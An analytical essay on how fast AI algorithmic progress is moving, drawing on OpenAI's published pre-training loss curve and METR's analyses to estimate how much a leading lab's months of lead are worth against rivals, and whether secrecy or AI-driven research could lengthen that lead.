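In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the research organisation METR. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, fell by about 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

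They measured loss, which does not translate directly into a value of $g$. But the calculation can be redone for different rates of progress. Doubling the rate squares the yearly factor, from 3 to 9.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Yearly factor, $g$ | Six-month lead is worth | Tenfold compute gap equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.7 times the compute | 25 months |
| Twice as fast | 9 | 3 times | 13 months |
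| 7.1 times as fast | About 2,400 | 49 times | 3.5 months |

The last row would be right only if better algorithms caused the whole change, which is very unlikely. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pre-training, and that when it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research and unused compute took effect at about the same time. If so, the steep fall will not last, and part of it came from more chips rather than better methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's loss had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which is consistent with this account. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, but doubts this.

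Broader measures of ability show less of a change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's observation that two capability indices, including Epoch AI's, stayed on trend when OpenAI's loss departed from its own. The clearest change in Epoch AI's index came earlier, when reasoning models arrived and the rate of progress roughly doubled. The middle row of the table is therefore a more sensible guide than the last row, although scores on the index also rise because companies use more compute.

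That faster pace makes Kimi K2.5 easier to explain. If distillation cut the compute Moonshot needed by a factor of four, better algorithms had to cut it by a further factor of about 2.8, which takes a little under six months when algorithms improve ninefold a year. Other combinations would fit just as well, but the example shows how a follower can offset most of a tenfold compute gap without knowing the leader's secrets.

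Faster progress makes each month of a lead more valuable, but it doesn't lengthen the lead. At the old pace, a rival four months behind could make up the difference with 1.4 times the compute, but at twice that pace it would need 2.1 times the compute.

### Could secrecy or AI researchers lengthen the lead?

In the simple model above, a leader can lengthen its lead by making its discoveries spread more slowly. If the average discovery took eight months to spread instead of four, the lead would double. Companies seem to believe that even measurements of their progress could help competitors. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information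 that could accelerate other AI developers".

A month later, Anthropic replied to OpenAI by publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which discusses how companies might agree on limits to the pace of development. OpenAI had admitted that publishing such figures shows competitors how far it has progressed. A rival that has given up on improving pre-training can also learn from a steep curve that large gains are still possible.

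Secrecy about methods has not yet kept followers far behind. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail, and DeepMind took seven months to build a better model. OpenAI stopped describing its methods with GPT-4 in 2023, and open-weight models have since trailed the best models by an average of three to four months. But more companies now have the chips and staff to follow, so the comparison doesn't show that secrecy is useless. Stricter secrecy might work better, but it would also hinder the leader's own research, as RAND's example of Dr. Chen illustrates.

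AI could have a larger effect on whether know-how keeps a lead alive. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, interprets METR's assessment as showing that AI labour has already about doubled the speed of progress, and that a shortage of compute for experiments has not held it back, though he thinks such a shortage could still appear. nostalgebraist attributes Anthropic's recent jump to the company's late start on large-scale reasoning training, which does not require AI to have done much of the research.

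If Davidson is right, the effect on a lead depends on how followers learn. Those who get most of their methods from the leader's papers, staff and products would stay the same number of months behind, while those who depend on their own research would fall further back. At the old rate of threefold a year, a leader doing two years' work in one would gain on a rival working at the old speed by another factor of three in compute every year.

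But the rival would also have AI models to do research. It can run an open-weight model about three months behind the best public one, and it can rent the best closed models if they are for sale, subject to filters like Anthropic's. It can't easily get the leader's unreleased models or enough chips to run thousands of copies at once. Epoch AI expected in April 2026 that this would widen the gap within a few years, even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. Such a lead would depend on chips at least as much as on know-how. A company like Moonshot, which did not have enough chips in July to serve its own customers, would have few to spare for automated research.
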